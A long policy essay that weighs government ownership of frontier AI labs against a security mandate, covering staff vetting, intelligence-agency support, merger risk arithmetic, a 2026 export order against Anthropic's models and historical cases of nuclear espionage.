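Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's SF-86. The lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort. A SenL-4 researcher or a visiting chip engineer needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the lab logs what they do.

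Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearance, but they doubt that it is good enough. A lab can use only sources that a private employer may lawfully consult, such as court records and former colleagues, and can't search intelligence services' files. If the NSA has intercepted a message in which a Chinese officer names an applicant, the lab's check won't reveal it. Lying to a private employer also usually risks only the job, while lying on the government's form risks prison.

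The draft names classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority as three ways to bring in the government. Contracts are probably the quickest because they use existing law. But a contract covers only the people who work on it, and a lab could lose it in an unrelated dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. That dispute led to a formal supply-chain-risk label in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

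Under an information-sharing arrangement, the lab could send an agency the names of people due to get sensitive access. The agency would search its databases and answer only "pass" or "fail", to avoid revealing secrets. Mitch and colleagues point to similar schemes for port workers and chemical plants. The chemical plant scheme, which ended when the law behind it expired, identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. Name checks are cheap and can cover foreigners, but they won't catch a spy whom no agency has noticed.

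Congress could create new legal authority in two ways. It could let DCSA grant full clearances to lab employees whose work is important to the nation, without requiring a contract. Mitch and colleagues note that this would work only for US citizens. Or it could let DCSA conduct a tailored investigation, for example into links with foreign intelligence services, and give the findings to the lab without issuing a clearance. That might also work for foreign researchers, though DCSA would need new powers and procedures first.

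The tailored investigation seems the best basis for a mandate, because it gives the lab what it most lacks and doesn't exclude people by citizenship. Mitch and colleagues would leave the final decision to the company, which is sensible for most jobs. But for the few jobs with access to the model weights, a mandate should probably let the government reject a candidate, since a lab that badly needs an engineer may dismiss a warning about them.

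### What vetting costs a lab

#### Foreign researchers

AI research depends heavily on people born abroad, many of whom are not US citizens. Reliable public counts for individual labs are hard to find, so the harm from a citizens-only rule is uncertain, but it could be very large. If 20 of the 50 people who train a lab's best model are foreign nationals, the rule would remove two-fifths of the team, including people who have given no reason for suspicion, while individual vetting might remove one or two.

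The damage would depend on what the lab was trying to protect. Few people need direct access to the weights, so a lab could reserve that access for people with full clearances and let everyone else work in the outer network. Most of the research staff know the algorithmic insights, so a lab that wanted to protect those in the same way would have to vet nearly everyone.

If a clumsy vetting rule drove researchers away, some might take their knowledge to China, which the rule was meant to prevent. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described how Beijing tempts researchers home with talent programmes and coerces others. He said that American policies which repelled foreigners had helped that effort, and he wanted Congress to attract and keep more foreign researchers.

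#### Delay and error

DCSA already has a large backlog, and in recent years applicants for top-secret access have often waited more than half a year. A researcher who joined a lab in January might not be able to work on its best model until the autumn, when the lab might already have replaced it. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if the lab takes extra precautions, which could mean an escort or work on less sensitive systems. Priority treatment would help more. Millions of Americans hold clearances, so putting a few thousand AI researchers first would hardly delay anyone else. Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic has asked for faster clearances for the industry.

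Screening will also flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its screening catches 60 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The lab will flag three spies and about 100 innocent people, and miss the other two spies. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate someone further, but a poor reason to dismiss them.

#### Employment law and departures

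Employment law limits how a lab may screen staff on its own. Mitch and colleagues note that California forbids employers to ask about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law also generally forbids employers to reject most permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that adopted a citizens-only rule without a mandate could therefore face lawsuits, while one that followed a mandate would have a defence. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) requires government investigators to avoid unlawful discrimination. A mandate should hold labs to the same rule, because managers under pressure may start to treat every researcher of Chinese origin as a suspect.

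Vetting does little to constrain people after they leave. The SL5 draft restricts former custodians of the weights, but California law voids most noncompete agreements. A lab can sue a former employee who hands over documents, but would struggle to prove that the employee had used a remembered idea. Criminal penalties reach further than a private contract, but they have the same problem of proof.

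### A citizenship rule in practice

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed something close to a citizens-only rule on Anthropic, though not to prevent theft. The order came days after the company launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The legal basis was US export control rules, which can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in San Francisco as an export to that person's home country.

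Fable 5 is a version of the Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. A company, which Gold (2026) identified as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported a way around the safeguards, and officials feared that users could bypass them. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. It could hardly have checked the nationality of hundreds of millions of people over a weekend. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed nationality checks. A columnist in Business Standard called the order "completely unimplementable", partly because many people working on the models at Anthropic were not Americans. On 26 June the government let some trusted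 American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The public accounts focus on customers and don't measure how much research stopped, so it is unclear from this case how badly a lab would suffer without its foreign staff. The case does show that citizenship is a crude test, because a French engineer with a spotless record lost access under the order while an American spying for China would have kept it. The government also gave no notice, so the company had no time to reassign people or set up separate teams.

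A mandate could avoid most of this. It could give labs a year or more to prepare, apply the strictest checks only to people with direct access to the weights, and admit foreigners who had passed an individual investigation. A state-owned lab might find this harder. If the government classified the lab's models, everyone who worked on them would need a clearance, which requires citizenship with rare exceptions. Government laboratories employ foreign scientists, but mostly on unclassified work.

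### What the intelligence services can lend

Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the commission that many AI companies are "relative upstarts" with little experience with sophisticated espionage. Their business also depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology.

He thought China had reasons both for and against stealing American AI. China blocks American models, favours its own chips, and may worry that a foreign model contains hidden triggers. He said American companies were racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies were trying to distribute cheap, adequate ones as widely as possible. But he thought the temptation to steal was growing. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public at the time, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. The leading labs also held lists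 of thousands of unrepaired software flaws that their models had found. A hacker could use such a list immediately, without needing chips to run a stolen model.

The state has five main kinds of help to offer against such thieves. Private companies already get all of them in some form.

| Help | Who provides it | Legal basis | Which companies get it now | What the state may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
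| Threat warnings | NSA, CISA, FBI | The agencies' security missions and a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information | Defence contractors, infrastructure operators, some large technology firms | How it learned of the threat |
| Investigation of suspected spies | FBI | Criminal law and court-approved surveillance | Potentially any company in the country | Whom it suspects, and why |
| Test attacks | NSA, CISA, military teams | The company's consent, often with a defence contract | Defence contractors, infrastructure operators | Its secret attack tools |
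| Secure facilities | DCSA and the intelligence agencies | Usually a classified contract | Defence contractors | Some technical standards |
| Deterrence | Justice, Treasury and State departments, Cyber Command | Criminal law, sanctions law, presidential powers | All companies, indirectly | Evidence and planned operations |

#### Threat warnings

The government might warn a lab's directors that China has made their company a priority, describe a campaign against AI firms, or list the internet addresses an attacker is using that day. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too many lists of addresses, which companies can often find for themselves, and too few warnings that a company is a priority target. Directors need to know how determined an attacker is to decide how much to spend on security.

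Most intelligence reports are secret because they would reveal how the agency got its information. An agency can instead share a "tearline", a short version that leaves out the source. Mitch and colleagues work through an example in which spies learn that someone is sending fake emails to AI labs. A lead agency passes a tearline to the labs, whose security teams search their systems for signs of the attack and report back even if they find nothing. The agency removes the companies' names, sends the results to the intelligence services, and gives more detail to any lab that the attacker had reached.

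Tearlines work well for facts such as a suspicious address, which a lab can block without knowing who discovered it, but badly for facts that point to their source. If only three officers in Beijing know that China has an agent on a lab's chip team, a warning to the lab could get an American informant killed. In some of these cases, the agency can brief a cleared manager in a secure room. Microsoft and Google already take part in classified sharing, but newer labs may lack the rooms or the cleared people. The manager also can't repeat the briefing to the engineers who must act on it.

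Earlier schemes for sharing threat information have a mediocre record. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, fewer than one in five security practitioners named a government programme as their main source of threat information. Companies complained of irrelevant material and too many agencies to deal with. Mitch and colleagues therefore recommend a single lead agency for the labs. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also recommends a single lead agency, along with regular classified briefings like those some infrastructure companies receive.

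Lohn wanted information to flow both ways between labs and the government. NSA centres would use what labs saw on their networks to guide government operations and warn other likely targets. But he described CISA, which is responsible for much of this work, as understaffed after layoffs, with uncertain leadership. He thought stabilizing and staffing CISA and the NSA's sharing centres should be a priority. Labs under a mandate would gain little from a right to warnings if these agencies lacked the staff to write them.

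#### Investigation of suspected spies

A lab can monitor its own computers, question an employee and dismiss him, but it can't follow him home, obtain his bank records or listen to his calls. The FBI can, with a court's approval where the law requires it, and it can do so for a private company as easily as for a government department. The prosecution of the Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets shows that the FBI already investigates suspected insiders at private companies.

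The FBI's interests sometimes differ from the lab's. A company that suspects an employee of spying wants to remove him immediately. Investigators may want him to stay for months so they can identify his handlers, and they may not tell the company about him at all. A mandate could reduce the danger by requiring the FBI to inform one cleared person at the lab whenever a suspect could access the model weights. That person could then move the suspect to harmless work under a pretext.

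#### Test attacks

Private security firms usually spend two or three months on a simulated attack. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA team that spent about eight months attacking one federal agency, which is closer to how a foreign intelligence service works. Some government teams also use secret intelligence to imitate the methods of Chinese and Russian hackers. The testers can tell a lab which vulnerability they exploited without handing over the tool they used.

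Government red teams are in short supply. They struggle to keep their staff, the armed forces request more of their time than they can give, and government cuts in early 2025 shrank CISA's team. Labs may also hesitate to let them in, since an embarrassing finding could lead regulators to act against the lab. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the attackers show the lab's defenders what they are doing. This would build trust, but it is a weaker test than a simulated surprise attack, which a mandate would eventually have to require.

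#### Secure facilities

Defence contractors already run shielded rooms that the government has inspected and approved for its most sensitive material. A company normally needs an agency to sponsor it for this approval, which raises the problem of the classified contract again. Congress could let an agency approve a lab's buildings based on what the lab itself keeps there. This would also replace the SL5 draft's weakest arrangement, in which a company's own security chief certifies its site.

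#### Deterrence

Only the state can impose sanctions, expel diplomats, charge foreign officers with crimes or disrupt their computers, and it can do so for a private lab as well as for one it owns.

It is doubtful that deterrence works well against espionage. Lohn recalled the hope, around the time of a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, that China would stop stealing corporate secrets for commercial gain and spy only on targets that the United States considered legitimate. He hears much less optimism today. The distinction between commercial and government secrets probably matters very little now, but if it still matters at all, a government takeover would slightly weaken the lab's protection, because spies are expected to steal government secrets.

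#### Making the help binding

Nearly all of this support is voluntary, and Lohn suggested two ways to attach duties to it. Congress could refuse labs public money, energy and relief from planning rules until they showed they could protect their technology. If no law passed, CISA might be able to order security measures itself, much as the Transportation Security Administration did for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. Lohn was rightly tentative about this, since it is unclear whether CISA has comparable powers over AI companies. The first idea looks stronger because labs badly want power stations and data centres, and a lab that turned down the state's help would lose much more than a government contract.

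### Objections to relying on the state's help

#### A determined insider can pass

Cleared people have leaked and spied, and vetting can't detect someone who becomes a traitor after passing it. Many vetting processes look mainly for terrorism and espionage, as Mitch and colleagues point out, so they may miss an employee who is careless or motivated by money.

A lab therefore has to assume that some spies will get in, and to limit what each can do. Suppose 40 people may work in the weight enclave, always in pairs. If one of them is a spy, he is never alone with the machines. If two are spies, they make up one of the 780 possible pairs. If the lab draws a new pair at random for each of two shifts a day, the two spies have about a 61 percent chance of working together at least once in a year. The two-person rule is thus a strong defence against one spy but a much weaker one against two, though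 they would still have to get the weights past the data cap or the guards.

State ownership would do little about this, since the government would apply the same clearance system to mostly the same employees.

#### The agencies may hold back

An intelligence service may tell a private lab less than it knows because it wants to protect its sources, doubts that a company full of young engineers can keep a secret, or is using a software flaw that the lab would want to fix. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it sometimes has to choose between getting a flaw fixed and keeping it secret to exploit.

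One remedy is to post a few intelligence officers at each lab. An officer who knew that a network switch was unsafe could tell the lab to remove it without explaining why. The Fable order shows the risk of unexplained instructions. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of it. Because the company couldn't examine the reasons, it could neither fix the fault nor show that the government was mistaken. A mandate should let a cleared manager see the evidence and a judge review it in secret, at least when an order would seriously damage the company.

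Government ownership would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Officials running a lab could act on a secret without having to persuade a separate company, and agencies might trust them more. But agencies also keep secrets from one another, and the NSA would still have to decide whether to disclose a useful software flaw, whoever owned the lab.

#### The lab may become dependent or watched

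A lab that depends on the government for investigators, warnings and buildings will find it hard to refuse its other demands. Anthropic's experience this year is a fair reason for concern. After the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label, the company sued and called the government's campaign retaliation for its position on safety. A federal appeals court declined to suspend the label in April, while another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of its models, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). The export order followed in June, and the Business Standard columnist suggested it might have been partly meant to pressure the company.

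The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Reuters quotes Altman as saying of the customer vetting, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers". None of this involved counterintelligence, but an administration willing to use export controls this way might also slow a disfavoured lab's clearances or leave it off the list of labs that receive warnings.

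Congress could make such pressure harder to apply. It could entitle every lab that meets the security standard to the same help, set deadlines for clearance decisions, and separate the officials who vet staff from those who negotiate contracts. It could also let labs appeal if an agency withheld help. Anthropic said in its statement that it accepts the government having the power to block unsafe releases if the process is set out in law, fair, and based on technical facts. These conditions would also suit government security support for labs.

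An agency with free access to a lab's systems could also use it for surveillance. Anthropic, for example, keeps the data of Fable's customers for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, so the agency could read a month of private conversations. Protecting the weights doesn't require access to customer records, so the law could bar government officers from reading them without a warrant and require the lab to log every system the officers enter.

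A state-owned lab would have no independence from the government, and its customers' conversations would be on government computers. Anyone who worries about dependence and surveillance therefore has more reason to oppose a takeover than a mandate.

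## What ownership adds to a mandate

Owning a lab means holding title to its shares, buildings and model weights. Operating it means hiring the staff, choosing what to train and running it from day to day. Legal authority is the power to give orders to the lab's owner or operator and punish refusal. A state can have any one of these without the others. OpenAI discussed offering Washington a 5 percent stake, according to July 2026 reports summarized by CoinGape. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has since sought, that stake would be worth $70 billion, but it would not entitle officials to change the company's security measures. In June the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models without owning any of its shares.

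The powers usually said to require ownership are keeping research secret, controlling publication, ending public sale of a model, providing armed protection, spending without limit, imposing a single chain of command, and merging the labs.

### Weapons laboratories and submarine fuel plants

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at laboratories that the government owns and contractors run. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, belongs to the Department of Energy, but most of its staff work for Triad National Security, a company formed by two university systems and the research non-profit Battelle. The department decides what work the laboratory does, pays for it and sets the security rules. It can replace the contractor when the contract ends.

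Private plants make the fuel for the Navy's nuclear submarines. BWX Technologies, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, owns one in Virginia and one in Tennessee, and both hold uranium enriched enough for a bomb. The company needs a licence from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires it to employ armed guards, have its staff vetted and submit to mock attacks.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Main source of the state's power |
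|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratory | The state | A contractor | Ownership and contract |
| Naval fuel plant | A private company | The same company | Licence and contract |
| Frontier lab under a mandate | A private company | The same company | Statute |
| Nationalized frontier lab | The state | The state | Ownership |

Daily security looks similar at Los Alamos and in Tennessee. Guards at both sites work for private employers under federal rules, and staff need federal clearance to handle the most sensitive material. Ownership lets the Department of Energy choose the research and replace the managers without buying new buildings. These rights are valuable, but they don't obviously make secrets harder to steal, and the laboratories' security record is mixed.

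The fuel plants are an imperfect model for AI labs. The plants' main customer is the government, which can pay for the guards through the price of the fuel. A frontier lab earns most of its money from the public, so its owners have more reason to resist a costly rule and less to fear from losing a federal contract. Uranium is also easier to track than model weights, because inspectors can weigh it and notice if some is missing. A thief can copy weights without removing the original, so a licence for an AI lab would have to rely on monitoring the data that leaves the lab.

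### Secrecy and publication

The Atomic Energy Act exempts nuclear science from the usual rule that the government can classify only information it owns or controls. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.725.3 Definitions* defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the plutonium or enriched uranium they need, and on the use of those materials to generate power. Only declassification takes information out of the category. The category applies no matter who produced the information, so a private inventor's work can be secret from the moment she writes it down.

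The government has used this power on a private technology. Australian scientists developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, in 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* describes it as extremely rare in American classification policy because it is both privately generated and classified. In June 2001, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that parts of it were Restricted Data. The technology nevertheless remained commercial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant that would use it, the Federation of American Scientists reported, and a private company, Global Laser Enrichment, held exclusive rights to the process, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

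So a firm can own, license and try to profit from something that it is not allowed to describe in public. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a firm objected. An official told Secrecy News (2001) that the classification had been "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. Such cases are also rare. When the Federation of American Scientists asked, the Energy Department's head of classification recalled at least one other offhand, also a laser method of separating isotopes. His predecessor remembered some work by KMS Fusion, a private company, in the early 1970s.

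Critics disliked the Department of Energy's power to make a private person's work secret, and in 1998 the department limited that power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) and adjacent sections, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could make that decision, personally and in writing, and the department had to publish a notice. The current Code still reserves the decision to those two officials. A law on AI secrets could include the same safeguard.

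The definition would be harder to copy. Bomb design is a narrow subject with few innocent uses, but the mathematics behind a frontier model is also used in translation software and spam filters. A law that made "advanced training methods" secret wherever they arose could make some doctoral theses illegal. Congress could avoid this by attaching secrecy to the licence. A company that trained models above a certain capability would have to keep its unpublished methods secret and have its staff sign secrecy agreements, while everyone else could still publish freely.

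The Constitution also sets limits that courts have not fully tested. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the state may silence someone who worked out a nuclear secret without access to classified files. The state has a stronger legal basis for silencing its own employees, because they promise secrecy when they take the job. But employees of private contractors make the same promise, so a licence that required it of lab employees would give the state most of the same protection.

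*Security Classification of Information*, a history of government secrecy, observes that so many leading academics had worked on the secret wartime bomb project that peacetime secrecy controls seemed less strange to them. AI researchers have no such shared experience, so they may be less willing to accept secrecy, whether a company or the state employs them.

### Ending sales, posting guards and paying the bill

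The government has shown that it can stop the sale of a privately owned model in an evening. Anthropic received the order about its Fable and Mythos models at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, and had disabled them for everyone by shortly after midnight, when *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the news. The Commerce Secretary's letter cited a 2018 export law that lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

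The order came quickly, but its legal basis was less impressive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable thing, such as a file sent abroad. That framework is an awkward fit for a model that answers questions from anywhere at any hour, and it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the answer or the capability. The government also hasn't published a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. A court might have narrowed the order if Anthropic had fought it.

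A statute could remove that doubt by barring a lab from offering public access to a model until it can protect the weights at the required level. The company might sue for compensation, which a state-owned lab would not do. Avoiding such a suit is an advantage of ownership because it saves the government money and litigation, but it does not make the weights any harder to steal.

Armed protection doesn't require government ownership. Federal law requires guards at the fuel plants, and in 2005 Congress allowed the NRC to authorize guards at certain private nuclear sites to carry machine guns, even where state law forbids it. Soldiers can also defend a private building if the threat becomes serious enough.

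Government laboratories have limited budgets, which Congress sets each year and can cut. A takeover would also be expensive before any money went to security improvements, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. If OpenAI were worth the $1.4 trillion it has sought, buying it would cost at least 14 times as much as the secure data centres that IFP prices at "tens of billions". The government would get a business in return, but it could destroy much of the value by withdrawing the best models from sale. A government willing to spend such sums on security could spend them at a private lab through grants and contracts.

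### Orders nobody foresaw

Government ownership does not guarantee a single chain of command. An instruction from the Energy Secretary to a guard at Los Alamos may have to pass through the agency that manages the weapons programme, then the contractor, then the guard company. A private lab with a strong chief executive may have a shorter chain.

The better argument for ownership concerns decisions that no rule covers. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that contracts are always incomplete, and that ownership is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Statutes are incomplete in the same way. Suppose a lab's security team finds that the software controlling the cooling system sends data to a server in Shenzhen. A state that owned the lab could order the system disconnected. A regulator with detailed rules on chips but none on cooling would have to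 find a clause that applies, and the company's lawyers might dispute that it does.

Congress could fill most of this gap by giving the regulator an emergency power to order any measure it judged necessary to prevent a theft. The lab would have to obey immediately, and a judge would review the order in secret within, say, 14 days. The June order suggests that a private company will obey such an instruction the same day. But the regulator can use the power only if it knows about the problem, and the lab's managers may not want to report it.

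Ownership could make a lasting difference to security work that inspectors can't see, such as how seriously a lab takes a rumour about a star researcher. A private manager keeps the money she saves by neglecting this work. A state manager gains less from neglecting it, but she also gains less from doing it unusually well, and she may want to hide an embarrassing lapse from her superiors. Permanent examiners and protected whistleblowers would narrow the difference but not remove it, so a mandate probably gives somewhat weaker protection than a well-run state lab on matters that depend on judgement and leave no record.

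### One project or several

Merging the labs is the most promising candidate for what ownership adds to a mandate, because three separate labs mean three networks, three sets of suppliers and three workforces that a spy could join. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research non-profit Forethought. They describe their analysis as a rough note in which they have limited confidence.

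Other things being equal, they expect one project to be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also be richer than any single lab, and would probably work closely enough with the government to receive the best protection the state can offer.

Other things might not be equal, however, because some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects. In Hadshar's example, three labs with 100 employees each merge into a national project to beat China, and the project grows to 1,000 employees. It then has a third as many networks but more than three times as many people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe. It is also a more valuable target, because a spy who got inside would find the country's best work in one place. China might commit more people to stealing it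 and might start sooner, which would leave the project less time to build its defences.

Hadshar and Davidson could not say which effects would be larger. They thought a merger would do more to protect models from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the greatest skill and the strongest motive. They also saw no reason in principle why the government could not provide or require strong security at several projects, although they noted that they were not security experts. They tentatively believed that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because they feared concentrated power.

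In one of several objections to the note, a reader argued that a group of projects is only as safe as its weakest member, and that more projects mean more people who might leak information. Hadshar replied that the weakest project only has to be safe enough, even if it is less safe than a single centralized project would be. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and perhaps to SL5. This is an informed guess, since she gave no calculation, but the range includes about the number of companies that now train the leading American models.

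The weakest-link problem exists even within a single government programme, as the F-35 fighter shows. China stole many of the plans for the F-35, partly by targeting less secure contractors, after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The plans were exposed because so many companies held pieces of them, and a merged AI project that shared its designs with dozens of suppliers would have the same weakness.

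Another reader argued that the comparison should hold capability fixed, because a model that can automate research is equally worth stealing whoever built it. On this view, a merged project would attract more spies only because it reached that capability sooner. Hadshar and Davidson answered that if the US put all its resources behind one project, China would conclude that AGI was decisive and would try harder to steal it. Whether this matters depends on how hard China is already trying. If American models are already its top target, a merger would not increase its effort. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the most extreme efforts had not begun, and if that is still true, a merger could provoke them.

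### The arithmetic of merging

Suppose three labs have equally good models and each faces a 10 percent risk of theft a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid theft that year is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 27.1 percent. If a mandate halves the risk at each lab to 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft falls to 14.3 percent. A single merged project is safer only if its annual risk is below 27.1 percent in the first case, or below 14.3 percent in the second.

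That is a lenient target for the merged project. Even if its chance of theft were 10 percent, twice the 5 percent at each of the three labs, the country would still be less likely to lose a model. This is the best argument for merger, and it shows why a regulator should care about the number of labs at the frontier as well as the security of each.

Extra attacks can erase the security advantage of merging the labs. If each serious attempt on the merged project has a 6 percent chance of success and China makes one attempt a year, the annual risk is 6 percent. Two independent attempts a year raise it to 11.6 percent, and three raise it to 16.9 percent, which is higher than the combined risk for three separate labs at 5 percent each.

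The labs' risks are also unlikely to be independent, since they buy similar chips, use some of the same software and would follow the same security standard. If each of the three labs still faces a 10 percent risk, but half of it comes from a shared flaw that would expose all of them at once, the chance of at least one theft is about 19 percent, down from 27.1 percent with independent risks. If all the risk came from shared flaws, the chance would be 10 percent, and the merged project would need a lower risk than that to be an improvement. However, shared flaws make a theft more damaging, because the thief gets every lab's model.

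Some models are also more worth stealing than others. Suppose two leading labs each face a 5 percent risk of theft and a careless third lab faces 30 percent. The chance of at least one theft is about 37 percent, mostly because of the third lab. But 80,000 Hours estimates that China is about half a year behind the leaders, so if the third lab is a year behind them, China's own models may already be better than that lab's. Without the third lab, the chance of at least one theft is just under 10 percent.

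Algorithmic insights are a reason to keep the labs separate. A thief who wants a good model needs only one copy, but three labs may know different things. If each lab's private knowledge counts as one unit, three separate labs, each with a 5 percent annual chance of theft, lose an average of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 units a year. A merged project with a 10 percent chance, in which a successful thief gets everything, loses 3 × 0.10 = 0.30. Merging would then make a theft less likely but double the expected loss of knowledge. Strict compartments inside the merged project would reduce that loss, but the project would give up the collaboration that was supposed to make it productive.

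### Merger without a takeover

Even if a single project is safer than several, the state need not own it. Private shareholders could own one merged company under a strict licence. A government could also buy three labs and keep them separate, as the US does with its rival weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The security gain from having fewer targets comes from merging the labs rather than from state ownership.

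Antitrust law would ordinarily block a private merger of the leading labs, so Congress would have to make an exception. The president may already have a cruder way to concentrate AI development, through the Defense Production Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the Act lets the executive make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the president used it to direct most of the country's AI chips to one project, nobody else would be able to train a frontier model, even though no company would change owners. The paper adds that experts dispute whether this could work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

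A less drastic option is for labs to share secure sites but remain separate companies. Several labs could rent space in the government-owned data centres that IFP has proposed, each with its own weight enclave but with the same guards, perimeter and inspectors. They could still compete over research and customers. Sharing a site would increase the danger from a common flaw, and the labs would need to be strongly isolated from one another. But most of the gain from merging labs comes from giving the state fewer places and systems to protect, and shared sites would capture a good part of that gain.

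### How long each route would take

A government can seize a company quickly. In April 1952 President Truman took control of most of the American steel industry overnight to prevent a strike, and told the companies' managers to keep running the mills. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A president who seized an AI lab without a clear statute would risk the same result, and might have to return the lab within months. A takeover meant to last would probably need Congress to authorize it, as a mandate does.

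Congress can take over a function quickly after a shock. Ten weeks after the September 2001 attacks, it made airport screening a federal job, and the new agency replaced the private screeners at nearly all commercial airports in about a year. A frontier lab employs far fewer people, but people who can defend a training cluster are much harder to train than baggage screeners. Mandates can be slower. Congress authorized the chemical plant security scheme in October 2006, and five years later officials had not approved a single plant's security plan. That scheme covered thousands of sites, so a regulator with five or ten labs should do better, but a law that took five years to have an effect would not be a substitute for nationalization.

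A mandate and nationalization both require the same slow work on buildings and chips, so the comparison depends on the risk before that work is finished. Suppose a lab faces a 20 percent annual risk now, and quick measures such as giving fewer people access would reduce it to 8 percent.

| Route | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover at once, no disruption | 8% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
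| Mandate after a year in Congress | 20% | 8% | 8% | 32% |
| Takeover at once, disrupted first year | 30% | 8% | 8% | 41% |
| Takeover after a year in Congress, then a disrupted year | 20% | 30% | 8% | 48% |

These figures are invented, and a takeover that went perfectly would do better than a mandate. But there are good reasons to expect disruption. New managers need passwords and administrator accounts, and each handover is a chance to steal one. If the government moves the weights to a safer site, it has to make and transport another copy. Joining several labs' networks could let an intruder in the least protected lab reach the rest. Some researchers would also resign and take their knowledge of the labs' methods with them.

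A mandate leaves people and machines where they are, which spares the lab most of this. Its weakness is the long notice it gives. If a law announces that strict vetting begins in 18 months, a foreign intelligence service knows how long its agents have to copy what they can reach. Congress could reduce the danger by making the simplest duties take effect as soon as the president signs the law: no new copies of the weights, no access for anyone who doesn't need it, and a log of everyone who has access. A lab could do these things within days, and the government could ask for them by contract while the bill was still in committee.

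## How state and private custodians have kept secrets

The theft argument for nationalization depends on the state guarding frontier models better than the labs do. The American government has guarded extremely valuable secrets since the 1940s, and official inquiries and court cases describe its worst losses in some detail. Companies have also lost valuable secrets, often through similar mistakes.

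### Secrets the state lost

The Manhattan Project's design for the plutonium bomb reached the Soviet Union before the bomb had been tested. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The historian David Holloway thought in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies, so the theft saved it perhaps two or three years.

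Fuchs began spying in Britain in 1941 and went undetected until 1949, when American codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet telegrams that pointed to him. Better vetting might have kept him out. The British security service had reports that he was a communist, but Britain vouched for him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, accepted its word.

Groves also wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. At Los Alamos he relaxed this rule because the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought the scientists could not design the bomb without discussing it across divisions. David Greenglass, an Army machinist there who also spied for the Soviet Union, could offer only rough sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses. Fuchs, who worked in the theoretical division, could describe the whole weapon. Both men worked for the same employer at the same site,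 and the difference in what they gave away came mostly from how much each was allowed to see.

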